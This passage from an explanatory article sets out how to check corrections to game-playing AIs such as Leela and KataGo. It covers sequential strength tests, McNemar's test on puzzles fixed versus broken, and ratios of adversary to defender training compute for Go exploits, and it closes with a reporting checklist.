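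Whether a change passes can depend on which hypotheses are tested. For another change that month, Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) gives two ratios for the same 288,570 games. The ratio was −0.64 for hypotheses of 0 and +2 points, which is inconclusive, and 7.72 for hypotheses of −1.75 and +0.25, which is a clear pass. The games were good evidence against a loss of 1.75 points, but they didn't show whether there was a gain.

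A developer who can accept a larger loss needs fewer games. Testing hypotheses that are five times as far apart takes only about a twenty-fifth as many. In *sprt and margin of error*, Linscott advises against using Fishtest's narrow limits when the expected difference is large. He was answering a developer whose test of the chess program Komodo had continued until one version led by 149 wins to 30.

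The match should also cover the thinking times people will use. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) describes a change that passed two tests for added strength with very long thinking times. With short ones, it lost an estimated 1.5 Elo (margin of error 1.5).

A strength match can miss a new error in rare positions, just as it missed the old one. The tester should therefore also give both versions the same large set of positions with known answers. Positions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about the difference between them. The ones that matter are the b positions that the correction fixed and the c positions that it broke. McNemar's test compares them:

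(b − c)² / (b + c)

Steering Leela away from safety fixed 519 puzzles and broke 129. The difference squared, divided by the total, is 390²/648, or about 235. If fixes and breakages were equally likely, this figure would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so luck can't explain the improvement. Sandmann and colleagues picked the steering strength that did best on these same puzzles, but this hardly matters, because the solve rate was 92.5%, compared with 92.4% in their split-half test.

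Despite the large statistic, the correction broke one puzzle for every four it fixed. Leela had originally missed about 1,140 of the 10,000 puzzles and solved about 8,860, so steering fixed 46% of the puzzles it had missed and broke 1.5% of those it had solved. At the same rates, steering would break more positions than it fixed wherever Leela already chose correctly in more than about 31 positions for each one it missed. In the puzzles, that ratio was only about eight. Ordinary games contain fewer winning sacrifices, so their ratio could well be above 31.

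The tester should then check whether the broken positions have something in common, which could point to a new misconception.

### What would a new exploit cost?

Even an imperfect correction is useful if it makes the next exploit expensive. A simple measure of this is

cost ratio = compute used to train the adversary / compute used to train the defender

The ratio of the attacker's training compute to the defender's means little without the attacker's win rate and the defender's amount of search. It is also only an upper limit on the ratio an attack needs, because a better training method might find an exploit with less compute. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* points out that the lowest ratio needed to win half the games can't be above 1, because an attacker could train an equally strong program with as much compute as the defender used. An attacker who could copy the defender's parameters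 would need no training at all.

The original ring adversary took 10% as much compute to train as the KataGo network it targeted. The adversary that beat KataGo's May 2024 network took 9%, so KataGo had not become harder to exploit relative to its own training compute. However, the newer adversary took more compute in total, 3,671 processor-days compared with 2,223, and won less often.

The result depends heavily on what each total includes. Most of the second adversary's 3,671 days came from earlier versions, and the last stage took only 293. KataGo's 41,511 days include about 23,100 from before it trained on any rings. All four of these ratios describe the same exploit:

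| Adversary's compute | All of KataGo's training | KataGo's training since it began to include rings |
|---|---|---|
| All training | 8.8% | 20% |
| Last stage only | 0.7% | 1.6% |

The ratio also leaves out failed attempts and wasted computing. The first adversary in the nine-round experiment took 703 processor-days, but the researchers counted 238, their estimate of what it would have taken with better settings. That is reasonable for predicting how much computing a well-prepared attacker would need, but the first attacker may need much more.

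The ratio also excludes the computation used for search during the games. An adversary might win only because it searches more than its victim. The researchers checked this for the three adversaries that performed poorly against deeper search. Even without searching, these adversaries won 13–29% of their games against victims that used 512 visits.

A high ratio can also be misleading. The adversary that beat the transformer had a ratio of 467%, partly because the transformer had trained only briefly and partly because the total included all the work on the original ring adversary. The training beyond that earlier work came to 73% of the transformer's own. Pelrine found the transformer the easiest of the corrected programs to beat by hand. An attacker who copies a published exploit may need no computing at all.

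### A checklist

The left column lists the steps, and the right column gives the minimum that a report of a correction should state.

| Check | State at least |
|---|---|
| Freeze the program and define the class and what counts as a failure | The version, the settings, the amount of search and both definitions |
| Repeat the original test with the old and new versions | The failures of each, the number of independent games and the highest plausible failure rate |
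| Test held-out positions, including some where the old rule was right | How the positions were divided, and the error on each kind before and after |
| Train fresh adversaries from at least two starting points | Their win rates at several levels of search, and whether they exploit the same class |
| Play a strength match | The two hypotheses, the result and the Elo difference |
| Compare both versions on the same positions | The numbers fixed and broken, and what the broken ones have in common |
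| Work out the cost of the cheapest exploit found | The compute of both sides, what each total includes and whether a person can copy the exploit |
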